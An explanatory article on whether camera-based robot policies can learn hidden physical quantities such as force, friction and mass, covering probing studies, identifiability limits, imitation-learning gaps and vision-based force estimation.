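# Can policies trained on one sense learn force, contact and other hidden physical quantities?

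## What would it mean for a policy that only sees to know a force?

Robots that handle objects increasingly run on learned software whose main input is camera images. The outcome of their movements also depends on quantities that cameras don't measure, such as weight, friction, stiffness and the force between finger and object. For example, a robot arm with cameras, a two-fingered gripper and no touch sensor may have to pick up a drink can that looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty. A 330-millilitre can has a mass of about 350 grams full and 15 grams empty, which gives it a weight of roughly 3.4 or 0.15 newtons. To hold a can of weight W, each finger must press with at least W/(2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and metal. If μ is 0.5, the full can needs at least 3.4 newtons per finger and the empty one 0.15. The full can slides out if the fingers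 press too lightly, and the empty one buckles if they press far too hard.

Suppose the robot lifts both cans without dropping or crushing either. Its software may have learned something about weight, or something else, such as which shelf the full cans stand on.

A policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations into its next actions. Many policies come from imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions from what the robot recorded at the time. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical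 Intelligence, describes a VLA that takes in camera images and outputs a list of about 38 numbers. The list is long enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled, and simpler robots have zeros in the places they don't need.

Contact means that two bodies touch. A force is a push or a pull, and a torque is the turning effect of a force, as when a hand twists a bottle cap. Such a quantity is hidden when it affects the outcome but is not an input to the policy. Robot policies usually have hidden quantities. The literature survey *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) describes the large general-purpose robot models of its time as relying exclusively on visual input and position control, which means they command where the arm should go but not how hard it should push.

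However, "exclusively visual" and "vision-only" usually just mean "without touch". Many policies described this way also receive proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots while they work, lists the inputs of Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 as an image, proprioceptive data and a language prompt. According to *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the vision-language part of MolmoBot, a VLA with openly available weights, works from images and the instruction, while the part that generates movements also reads the state of the joints.

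If the policy orders the fingers to close completely on the can and they stop 66 millimetres apart, the joint readings alone show that something solid is between them. An arm that hangs a little lower than its commanded position is probably carrying a load. A policy with access to such readings has evidence about force that doesn't come from a camera. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on this kind of signal in *Disambiguate Gripper State in Grasp-Based Tasks*. They trace ambiguity about the gripper's state to missing touch feedback, and use a force-controlled gripper as a substitute touch sensor.

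### Four claims

"The policy knows the force" can stand for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The policy succeeds at a task whose outcome depends on the force.
2. The force is decodable from the policy's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for a given input.
3. The policy uses this encoded information: when someone alters it, the actions change.
4. All this still holds when appearance and physics come apart, for example with objects that look alike and differ in weight.

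Success is the easiest sign to observe and the least informative. With the figures above, a fixed squeeze of 5 newtons per finger holds both cans, so a policy that never varies its grip will pass if the empty can withstands that force. Moving slowly also helps. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to moving a chair with a car. At low speed, the driver only has to control position and can ignore force. So a robot can succeed at a task that involves force because its designers, or the people who demonstrated the task, found a way to make the exact force unimportant.

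Researchers test whether a quantity is decodable by recording activations over many trials and training a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict the quantity from them. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a probe on the vision-language part of MolmoBot distinguished contact from no contact with 91.3% accuracy. But in an ordinary run, the gripper is low, close to the object and about to lift whenever it touches, so a probe could score well by detecting any of these instead. The study therefore also forced touches and slips at unusual moments, and the probe still scored well above chance on them. Similarly, if every full can in the recordings has a red label and every empty one a blue label, a probe can predict weight perfectly from colour alone.

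A policy can also encode information that does not govern what the robot does. The clearest recent example concerns language rather than force. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that completed between 98% and 100% of a set of simulated pick-up tasks. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in plain view. In 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, the robot still went for the old object, even though linear probes recovered the new target from the activations with high accuracy. The instruction did have some effect on the actions, since replacing it with a random sentence lowered the policies' success. But the scene determined which object the robot picked up, which the near-perfect scores on the original tasks had not revealed.

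Something similar happens with force, even when a policy receives it directly as an input. *FACTR* (2025) describes policies that largely ignore their force readings because training leads them to rely on the images, and it blurs the images early in training to correct this. If a policy can ignore measured force, it can certainly ignore force that it has to infer from pixels.

Suppose the can-lifting policy has passed every test so far. It lifts the cans, a probe recovers "full" or "empty", and the gripper squeezes harder when an experimenter shifts the activations from the "empty" pattern to the "full" one. Label colour can produce all of these results if full cans have red labels and empty cans have blue ones. In that case the network encodes red and blue, the probe's author has named the two patterns "full" and "empty", and the grip follows the colour. If an empty can is given a red label,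 the gripper may crush it. Only a test that breaks the link between label and weight can expose this, and passing that test rules out only a reliance on labels. The policy could still be relying on the shelf, the lighting or the time since the start of the task.

### Cues and correlates

A policy without touch has to infer force from something visible, so relying on appearance is not a failing in itself. What matters is whether the force helps cause the visible feature or only accompanies it. When a full can slides down between the fingers, its weight helps cause the slip, so the slip is a physical cue. The red label is a correlate because it appeared on full cans in training but the weight didn't produce it. A change of supplier can break the link between label and weight, while the link between slip and weight holds wherever the same mechanics apply.

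Visual cues can be ambiguous or appear too late. A can that slips may be heavy, wet or loosely held, so slip alone does not reveal its weight, and slip is visible only after the grip has begun to fail. In some scenes, the images do not determine the force at all.

Visual correlates of force can be subtle. In *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025), a robot learned from ten demonstrations to spin a loose nut along a screw by rubbing it quickly with a finger. The policy succeeded with force information among its inputs but failed with none in its inputs or outputs, often stopping where the gripper overlapped the nut in the overhead camera's image. This overlap usually accompanies contact, but it also appears when a finger hovers above the nut. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of inferring contact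 from the image, especially as the policy had little access to earlier frames. This was one task with very little data, and a better-placed camera might have changed the result.

### The dispute over visual data

Robot companies now have a commercial stake in whether visual data alone is enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it is not in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, writing that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data." He was criticizing Figure, which plans to teach its humanoid robots from first-person video of people, and Tesla, whose workers reportedly wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up.

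Brooks argues that the three great successes of learning from raw data, which are speech recognition, image labelling and language models, used data that were less raw than they seem. Engineers had first built front ends that extract what matters from the signal, such as the frequency bands of speech. They could do so because people had long had ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and text for other people. Nobody can yet properly capture, store or replay touch, although human dexterity depends heavily on it. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors in the skin of the hand, and two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

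The match videos support a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. She did light the match, using her eyes and what feeling remained in her hand and muscles. A person who loses touch for an afternoon also differs from a system that has never had it and has practised without it. The argument about front ends is better because it concerns what the data contain. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, agrees with its core. He told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed for intelligent force control, though he also called it an overstatement to say that every useful manipulation task requires force control. Experimental evidence also supports the argument. In *OSMO* (2025), a policy that learned from people wearing a touch-sensing glove clearly outperformed vision-only policies at wiping, which requires sustained contact.

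The best argument on the other side is that forces have visible effects, which a well-placed camera can pick up. Holson used to doubt this. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published the same month as Brooks's essay, set robots fifteen household challenges and listed the lack of touch and force feedback among the main limits of current methods. Brooks quoted the list with approval. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed eleven of the fifteen, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said that the company used no force sensing and that its work was "100 percent vision-based". A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, lets the system "see forces by seeing how everything smushes": the rubber on the fingers gives way, the knife bends, and the bread flattens.

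That claim about physical cues is plausible, but the demonstrations establish only that the policy sometimes succeeds. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks. A model without prior training on robots had no successes when given the same data, so broad experience of handling things evidently mattered. The success rate doesn't show whether the policy tracks the bending of the knife or has learned a spreading motion that suits this bread and this table. Holson himself warns that the policy might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. "100 percent vision-based" may also need qualifying, since the company's earlier π0.5 receives joint readings.

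### The argument from teleoperation

Supporters of the visual bet have another argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of what images contain. If a person steers a robot through a task while watching it on camera, with no force feedback, then what the person saw was enough for that task. Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, comes close to making this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He says that robots built over ten years earlier could already clean a whole home when a person steered them, and that a model should be able to automate any task for which people can collect data. He is arguing that robots lack intelligence, not hardware, and he does not mention touch. But his argument extends easily to sensing, because the operator's success shows that some way of getting from images to adequate actions exists.

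This is sound, but it covers only the tasks that operators can do, and only as well as they do them. As Holson put it, "The robot can only ever perform as well as the human teleoperation". How much operators lose without force feedback depends on the task. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026), touch feedback did not help in a one-handed task that operators could see well, but it clearly helped in a two-handed one. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026), fifteen participants used a robot hand to move a paper cup. They succeeded in 7 of 45 trials with no display of force, and in 16 of 45 when arrows on the screen showed the forces. Even with the arrows, they failed in most trials and dropped the cup no less often (23 trials, against 18 without arrows).

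Demonstrations can differ in how well they train a policy even when operators are equally successful. In *ACE-F* (2025), people teleoperating a simulated lifting task did about as well with force feedback as without it, but the policy trained on the force-feedback demonstrations did significantly better. This may have little to do with regulating force. Operators were slightly faster with the feedback, probably because they could feel the gripper touch the table and used that as the cue to close it.

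The deeper gap is between what the operator knows and what the policy learns from. Someone who steers a gripper towards a can has lifted thousands of cans by hand and uses that experience to interpret the image. People can judge some forces by eye, though imperfectly. The recording contains the images and movements but not the operator's experience. If the operator squeezed harder because a can looked full, and the full cans happened to have red labels, a policy can reproduce all of those demonstrations by squeezing harder when it sees a red label.

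## When do images determine a force, and when do they not?

A policy needs the red label only if the rest of the image does not determine the weight. This depends on the physics of the scene and on the camera, so one can often work it out before training any network. A quantity is called identifiable from images if different values of it always produce different images.

Let h be the hidden quantity, v everything else that may vary in the scene (positions, lighting, other physical properties), and R(h, v) the resulting images. Then h is identifiable if R(h, v) = R(h′, v′) implies h = h′. If two scenes with different h give the same images, no network, however large, can use those images to distinguish them. In practice, the images must also differ by more than the camera's noise.

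In *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider every set of parameter values compatible with the videos. Under their assumptions, a quantity is identifiable exactly when it has the same value in all of these sets. A video can therefore determine the ratio of two unknowns without determining either one.

Whether images determine a force also depends on what can vary. If all the full cans in a training set have red labels and the empty ones don't, the images determine a can's weight within that set. That correlation may not hold outside the set, where full and empty cans can have the same label.

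### Deformation

Many objects behave roughly like springs when pressed lightly, so the force is F = k·u, where u is the surface's displacement and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. A camera can at best measure u. Two blocks of foam may look the same, but denting one by 2 millimetres with a finger takes 1.0 newton if its stiffness is 500 N/m and 1.6 newtons if it is 800 N/m.

With hard objects, even u is too small to measure reliably from images. A force of 1 newton on a contact with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m moves it by 0.02 millimetres. If an image 1,000 pixels wide covers 300 millimetres of table, that movement is a fifteenth of a pixel. Software can detect some shifts smaller than a pixel, but telling 1.0 newton from 1.1 here would require detecting a shift of 0.002 millimetres, or 1/150 of a pixel.

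Images work best for estimating force when the spring is part of the robot, such as the rubber on the fingers that Holson mentioned. That rubber has much the same stiffness in every demonstration, so a network could learn how its flattening relates to force without anyone measuring k. The learned relation would be wrong if someone fitted harder rubber.

The arm can act as a spring too. In *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators*, Gholampour, Slightam and Beaver (2025) programmed an industrial arm to yield to loads with an adjustable stiffness. A 1.5-kilogram load made it sag 46.8 millimetres at a stiffness of 300 N/m, 8.1 millimetres at 1,800 N/m and 3.5 millimetres at 2,500 N/m. Someone who saw the arm sag 8.1 millimetres without knowing the stiffness could not tell whether the load was 0.25 kilograms (at 300 N/m) or 2.1 kilograms (at 2,500 N/m).

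Forces can be even harder to infer from images of doors, lids and levers, because their mechanisms are hidden and their resistance changes with the angle. In *HapTwin* (2026), an estimate from vision followed the motion of such objects, but its force error was up to 11 times that of a method that learned from measured forces.

### Motion

Newton's second law, F = ma, has the same structure, with mass in place of stiffness. If a cup accelerates at 2 m/s², the net force on it could be 0.4 newtons, for a mass of 0.2 kilograms, or 1.0 newton, for a mass of 0.5 kilograms. Multiplying every mass and every force in a scene by the same factor leaves all the movements unchanged, so movement alone can determine only their ratios.

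Video reconstruction repeatedly runs into this limit. *SMASH* (2016) recovered the relative mass of two colliding objects from video and noted that absolute mass requires a reference measurement. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) estimated the properties of thrown objects from their free flight. After eight throws, the error was still 0.74 times the spread of the initial guesses for absolute mass, but only 0.006 times the spread for the ratios of inertia, which govern how an object tumbles.

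Even recovering the full equation of motion from video may not determine the force. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Physics from Video* (2026), study systems that obey z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0, such as a weight bobbing on a spring. They prove that one clip can determine both coefficients if the system swings for long enough (two full periods always suffice), while systems that settle without swinging require three different trajectories. But for a weight on a spring, γ₀ is the stiffness divided by the mass. A 0.2-kilogram weight on a 20 N/m spring and a 0.5-kilogram weight on a 50 N/m spring both take 0.63 seconds per swing, so they can move identically under different forces.

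A known force would supply the missing scale, but unknown friction can still leave the mass undetermined. In *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics*, Kandukuri, Achterhold and colleagues (2020) analysed a block pushed across a flat surface with a known force f. Its acceleration is f/m − μg, where m is the mass, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. If a push of 2 newtons accelerates the block at 2 m/s², it may have a mass of 0.5 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.20, or 0.2 kilograms and 0.82. They therefore fixed one of the two and learned the other. To learn both, they let the block collide with a second block of known mass. By the same equation, a second push with a different known force would also determine both.

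Robot arms usually hide even the differences that F = ma would make visible, because they are heavy and their controllers correct deviations from the commanded position. In the public datasets of simulated demonstrations examined in *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (Park, Bronars and Agrawal, 2026), the arms resisted acceleration at the point of contact like a mass of 6 to 16 kilograms on average, while the objects weighed 8 to 250 grams. The arm and object accelerate together, so their acceleration depends on their combined mass. With a 10-kilogram arm, swapping the empty can for the full one raises the combined mass from 10.015 to 10.35 kilograms, or about 3%. This affects only the motion before the arm and object settle, because under a fixed command they settle in the same place whatever their mass. When the arm lifts something, gravity adds a lasting sag, but a stiff controller keeps it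 small.

*Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) compared soft and stiff controllers on a policy trained by imitation, which had to pour while carrying an unexpected load of 0.85 kilograms. With the soft controller, the arm gave way and hit the table in all three trials. With the stiff one, it followed the intended path more closely but still failed twice. Because a stiff arm gives way less under a load, choosing stiff control for accuracy also removes much of the visual evidence of weight.

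### Forces that cancel

Suppose two fingers hold a rigid 0.5-kilogram block still, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.5. The block's weight W is 4.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least W/(2μ) = 4.9 newtons. The block stays up whether each finger presses with 5 newtons or 50. The extra 45 newtons from each side cancel, so nothing moves, and a rigid block does not visibly deform. If the weight and friction are known, the image gives a lower limit for the grip force but no upper limit. The upper limit matters for a thin glass because too much force will break it, and the glass looks intact until that happens.

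Pham, Kheddar and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Force Sensing from Vision*, faced this problem when they estimated the forces of a human hand from video. They used one camera that records colour and depth, and an object whose shape, mass and friction they knew. Their software tracked the hand and object, computed the object's acceleration, and then derived the total force and torque that the fingers must supply. Infinitely many combinations of finger forces produce the same total, so among those that friction allows, the software chose the one with the smallest sum of squared forces. The estimated total agreed well with measurements from force sensors in the object, but the estimated individual forces were too low, because people grip harder than they need to.

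Pham and colleagues then filled the gap with data on how people apply force when they hold and move an object. Six people moved a box fitted with force sensors in 160 recordings of about ten seconds each. One neural network learned how much extra force people apply in a given movement and grasp, and another learned how they divide it among the fingers. The final estimate combined these predictions with the total force from the video. To test how well this carried over to new people and grasps, they trained the networks on one person, one grasp and one mass. The average error was 10.7% under the same conditions, 10.9% for a new person and 14.6% for a new grasp.

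People grip in similar ways, so a prediction based on habit is often good, but the networks don't measure how hard someone squeezes. If someone moved the box in the same way while deliberately squeezing twice as hard, the networks would receive the same inputs and give the same answer. The later journal version, *Hand-Object Contact Force Estimation From Markerless Visual Tracking* (Pham, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2017), accordingly describes its estimates as compatible with both the observations and how people naturally handle objects. *HOForce* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a recent system for two hands and two touching objects, still requires the shape, weight and friction of the objects in advance.

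Squeezing leaves visible traces in a soft body. Pham and colleagues cite earlier systems that estimate fingertip force from the colour of the fingernail, which changes as pressure displaces the blood. These systems need a close, sharp view of the nail and calibration for each person. An ordinary camera filming the whole scene does not resolve such traces.

### Friction

A firm grasp can look the same in an image across a range of friction coefficients, μ. A contact holds as long as the sideways force on it is at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. If two fingers each press a block with 10 newtons and carry half its weight, 2.45 newtons, the block stays put for any μ of at least 0.245, so fingertips with coefficients of 0.3 and 1.0 look the same. Force sensors do not help either, because a firm grasp is compatible with any ratio of sideways to pressing force below the limit,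 as *Recognizing Orientation Slip in Human Demonstrations* (2021) notes.

The inequality becomes an equation only at the point of slipping. In *In-Hand Object-Dynamics Inference using Tactile Fingertips* (2020), a robot hand loosens its grip until the object slips, then calculates the friction coefficient from the forces just before the slip. A camera records the slip but not those forces. For the block, that leaves one equation, W = 2μN, where N is the force per finger and all three quantities are unknown.

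### What training does with an open quantity

A network trained to predict a hidden quantity outputs a value even when the images don't determine that quantity. Suppose that 80% of the cups in a training set have a mass of 0.2 kilograms, the other 20% have a mass of 0.5 kilograms, and they all look alike. If training minimises the squared error, the best single prediction is the average, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 kilograms, which is wrong for both kinds of cup.

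More data of the same kind only brings the network's estimate closer to 0.26 kilograms. That estimate reflects the mix of cups in the training set, not the mass of the cup in view. The error still looks tolerable in a summary because it averages zero and its typical size is 0.12 kilograms. In a kitchen where half the cups are heavy, the average mass is 0.35 kilograms, but the network still predicts 0.26.

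More precisely, the network learns to predict the average weight of cups that look the same. If 60% of the tall cups are heavy, it predicts 0.38 kilograms for a tall cup. If all the heavy cups are red and none of the light ones are, it predicts 0.5 for red cups and 0.2 for the rest, with no error. Any feature that narrows the possibilities lowers the training error, whether or not the weight causes that feature. Correlates therefore help the network most when physical cues are missing.

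The same happens with actions. Suppose demonstrators know what each cup contains and grip it with 1.5 times the minimum force. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, this is 2.9 newtons per finger for light cups and 7.4 for heavy ones. A policy that learns the average grips every cup with 3.8 newtons and drops the heavy ones, which need at least 4.9. If the demonstrators had used twice the minimum, the average would have been 5.1 newtons, which holds every cup, just as one fixed squeeze held both cans.

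*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that when a teacher has more information than the student, the student's closest possible imitation is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. One of the paper's examples has four doors. The first is worth 1 point but opens only with a code, which the student would have to find by trial and error. One of the other three is worth 2 points, and the remaining two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 points and always opens it. The student learns to pick one of those three doors at random, which loses two thirds of a point on average, although finding the code would have earned 1.

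The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes training objectives that preserve alternative behaviours instead of averaging them into one compromise. With the cups, a policy trained this way would use the light grip 80% of the time and the firm grip 20% of the time, whichever cup it was holding. Each grip would be one that a demonstrator had used, but a heavy cup would get the firm grip only one time in five.

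According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap between teacher and student can close completely if the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes. A teleoperator who sees only the robot's camera images meets this condition, unless they know something else about the cups, for instance because they filled them.

### Memory and deliberate action

The discussion so far assumes a fixed set of images. A robot can also change what the images show by acting on objects in a way that makes light ones respond differently from heavy ones, or slippery ones from rough ones.

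Tilting a surface makes it possible to measure friction from images because the mass cancels. On a slope of angle α, an object with friction coefficient μ slides with acceleration a = g(sin α − μ cos α). *IRIS* (2026), a collection of real videos for testing such estimates, uses this to calculate μ = tan α − a/(g cos α). For example, an object that accelerates at 2 m/s² down a 30-degree slope has a friction coefficient of 0.34. A robot could also tilt a tray slowly until the object starts to slide. The tangent of the angle at that moment is the coefficient of static friction. Both methods work without a force sensor, but they can't determine the object's mass.

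If the stiffness of one of two touching bodies is known, squeezing them together can reveal the stiffness of the other, because they press on each other with equal force. For example, if a rubber fingertip with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m flattens by 2 millimetres against a paper cup, the force is 2 newtons. If the cup dents by 4 millimetres under that force, its stiffness is 500 N/m.

A robot can test a can's weight by lifting it a short way and seeing how far its arm sags. An arm that yields like a 300 N/m spring sags by about 11 millimetres under the full can and 0.5 under the empty one. At 2,500 N/m it sags by only 1.4 and 0.06 millimetres, so the test works best with a soft arm. A policy that receives only the current image cannot tell how far the can has sunk. It also needs memory, so that it can compare the image with an earlier one or with the height it commanded.

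Some physical quantities can be separated only by combining measurements from two different actions. Hyland, Xiao and Onal (2026), in *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping*, first slide an object across a table, which gives the product of its mass and friction coefficient. Then they press on it and tip it, which gives the mass regardless of friction, and dividing the product by the mass gives the coefficient. In simulation, Mabrok (2026), in *Open-World Law-to-Action*, separates load from friction by reversing the direction of movement. If it takes 12 newtons to raise a part slowly and an upward force of 4 newtons to lower it slowly, the load is 8 newtons and the friction is 4. Raising the part without also lowering it would give only their sum. Both methods rely on measured forces, so a vision-only policy could copy the movements but couldn't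 do the calculation.

Some evidence suggests that acting helps even without any feeling of force. In *Sensing the properties of virtual objects without physical feedback* (Roebuck Williams, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), 28 people compared the rigidity of simulated molecules in virtual reality. They could detect differences of 11.5% when they pulled at the molecules themselves, but needed differences of 18.5% when they watched recordings of an experimenter doing it. The pull depended on the distance between hand and atom, so both the cause and the response were visible. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing one's own pulls from that of knowing how one's hand moved.

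Imitation is a poor way to learn such behaviour. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that experts who already know the hidden state never show how to discover it. Someone who has just put the full cans on the left has no reason to lift one to test its weight, so a policy trained on their demonstrations will not learn to do so. The demonstrations would have to come from people who don't know which cans are full.

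## How accurately can a model read force from images when it is trained to?

The physics of a scene limits what any network can learn from images of it. To find out how much a network can extract in practice, researchers train one on images paired with measured forces, then compare its predictions with new measurements. Such a network has an advantage over most vision-only policies, because it receives the correct force for every training image. The method has four steps:

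1. A camera films the contact while a force sensor measures it. The sensor may sit under the object, inside it or on the tool.
2. Camera and sensor run at different rates, so software matches each image with the force reading nearest to it in time.
3. The network outputs a force for each image or short clip, and training reduces the squared difference between output and measurement. This is called regression.
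4. The researchers test the network on recordings that they kept out of training, ideally of new objects. They report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the mistakes, or the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight and is never smaller on the same data.

The measured error depends strongly on which recordings are used for testing. Masui, Kume and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based estimation of manipulation forces by deep learning of laparoscopic surgical images*, pressed excised pig kidneys with forceps fitted with a force sensor, and trained networks on endoscope images cropped to the tips of the forceps. The mean absolute error was about 0.1 newtons on the images a network had trained on, and 0.27 to 0.41 newtons on new images from the same recordings. The median error was above 0.5 newtons on recordings left out of training entirely. They trained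 a separate network for each kidney, so even this last test did not involve a new kidney.

### A flexible finger as a force gauge

The most direct way to make force visible is to give the robot fingers that bend. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gripper with Fin Ray fingers, ribbed frames of soft plastic that curve around whatever they press on. A camera on the wrist films the fingers up close.

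The training data came from pressing a hand-held version of the gripper against 19 printed contact pieces mounted on a force sensor. Two sensors provided the labels, a Mitsumi resistive sensor and a six-axis ATI sensor, and only the force along one axis was kept. The 117 recordings total 47.5 minutes. Before an image reaches the network, software isolates the gripper, discards the rest of the image and keeps only the gripper's edges, so the network can't use an object's colour or the background to predict force.

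On three further recordings with 442 frames, the mean absolute error was 0.91 newtons, about the weight of 93 grams. That is accurate enough to distinguish the grip needed for a full can of drink (3.4 newtons per finger in the earlier example) from the grip needed for an empty one (0.15 newtons), but not to set the lighter grip precisely. A weak baseline, a straight line fitted to the gripper's motor current, was off by 4.20 newtons on average and often indicated a substantial force when the true force was close to zero.

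To train a policy, Chen and colleagues then recorded 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks and used the estimator to label every moment with an estimated force. The policy learned to predict both an action and its force from two cameras and proprioception. Its outputs are partly random, so at each step the robot draws 32 different proposals and carries out the one whose predicted force is closest to a target. The researchers chose the target for each task from the forces in its demonstrations. For one view of a soda can, the predicted forces ranged from 4.45 to 6.36 newtons, and the robot carried out the proposal with the lowest force.

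This selection worked better than carrying out a single random proposal. Out of 15 trials per task, successes rose from 7 to 13 for moving an empty can, from 0 to 11 for picking a berry, from 1 to 7 for pivoting a metal plate upright, and from 4 to 11 for inserting a plug.

The gains suggest that the predicted forces help separate better actions from worse ones. They don't show that the policy monitors force as it works. The estimator isn't used after training, so nothing corrects a wrong prediction. Unlike the estimator, the policy also receives the whole scene, so it could predict force from the object's appearance or the stage of the task. Any consistent rule for choosing among proposals might have helped somewhat, since random draws make successive actions less steady. Both versions used the same trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained without force labels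 would have performed.

### Calculating force from the finger's shape

*A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (Zuo, Yang and Chua, 2026) uses a mechanical simulation, rather than a learned model, to calculate force from the shape of a gripper's flexible fingers. A network locates 15 points on each finger in images from a wrist camera that also records depth. The simulation then finds the force that would bend the finger into the observed shape. The network learned from 300 images in which people had marked the points, so it needed no force labels, but the researchers tuned the simulation for each contact position.

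The root-mean-square error was 0.23 newtons while the grip tightened and 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp, with forces of up to about 11 newtons. These errors are smaller than those of Chen and colleagues, but the grippers, objects and test procedures differ, so a comparison within the study is more informative. Zuo and colleagues also trained an ordinary regression network on 3.4 hours of video of the gripper holding a cylinder and a cube. The network and the simulation were both accurate on those two objects. On an asymmetric object that was new to both, only the network became much less accurate.

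The simulation needs the right contact location between the object and the finger. This kind of finger is stiffer in some places than in others, so the same amount of bending can correspond to very different forces. When the object touched the upper part of the finger but the simulation placed the contact on the lower part, the error rose from 0.22 to 5.91 newtons. The system therefore reconstructs the object's shape and position and calculates where it meets the finger. Large objects still cause errors by hiding some of the points. The plastic also doesn't unbend along quite the same path as it bent, which makes the estimates worse while the grip loosens. In a demonstration, the gripper lifted a potato chip with a force of 5 newtons. The chip broke at 5.43 newtons, a margin slightly smaller than the system's typical error over a whole grasp.

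### Using the bending without newtons

A policy may not need the force in newtons. In *VISTA*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced the inner edges of two flexible fingers in camera images, calculated how far each point had moved relative to the rigid base, and gave these displacements to a policy as an extra input.

*VISTA* tested policies trained on demonstrations with a single object, 4 centimetres wide. With objects of other widths, the policy that received the displacements succeeded in every trial. A comparison policy that had a wrist camera but no displacements succeeded in half of them, and never with an object narrower than 4 centimetres. It closed the gripper to about that width and then lifted, whether or not it was holding anything. In the demonstrations, an opening of 4 centimetres had always accompanied contact, so the opening predicted contact perfectly until the object's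 width changed. In another test, the experimenters knocked the object back onto the table during the lift. The policy with displacements grasped it again in four of five trials, while the comparison policy kept rising with an empty gripper every time.

Like the rubber fingertips discussed earlier, all three systems make force visible through a part whose stiffness stays the same from training to use, so they don't need the stiffness of the berry or can. Zuo and colleagues need a value for the part's stiffness in their simulation, Chen and Wu's network learns its effect from examples, and VISTA only needs that stiffness to stay constant. Wear could change the part's stiffness in all three systems. The VISTA gripper withstood more than 1,000 trials without structural damage, but Zuo and colleagues do not model how the plastic ages.

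### Tissue of unknown stiffness

Many surgical robots have no force sensor at the tip, since one would have to be small, affordable and easy to sterilise. Images show the patient's tissue deforming, but its stiffness is usually unknown, so the deformation alone is not enough to determine the force.

Masui and colleagues, some of whom are surgeons, believe they can judge the forces in the kidney study by eye. They treated anything above 0.5 newtons as too strong. In recordings left out of training, a network that received the whole image correctly classified a median of 73.7% of moments as above or below this limit. Cropping the image to the forceps tips raised this to 86.4%. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the output showed them concentrated around the tips after cropping, rather than scattered across the scene. Like cutting out the gripper, cropping removes many places where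 a network could find a correlate of force. But it did not significantly reduce the error in newtons, and the median error was as large as the 0.5-newton limit.

In *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning*, Chua, Jarc and Okamura (2020) tested more systematically how accurate such estimates remain under new conditions. An operator used a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot, to press and pull a silicone sheet on a force sensor. One network received a single camera image, a second received 54 readings of the robot's state, including joint positions, speeds and motor torques, and a third received both. The table gives their root-mean-square errors in newtons, averaged over the three directions of force.

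| Input | Original tool and material, ten positions | New tool | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| Robot state only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The image-only network predicted an almost constant force on the new material, a stiffer silicone dyed red. If it had measured the dent correctly and applied the old stiffness, its predictions would have risen and fallen with the true force, but by too little. This suggests that it also failed to recognise the deformation in a material that looked different. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because colour and stiffness changed together. Images also harmed the combined network, which did twice as badly on the new material as the network without images. With the new tool, however, the combined network did slightly better than the other two.

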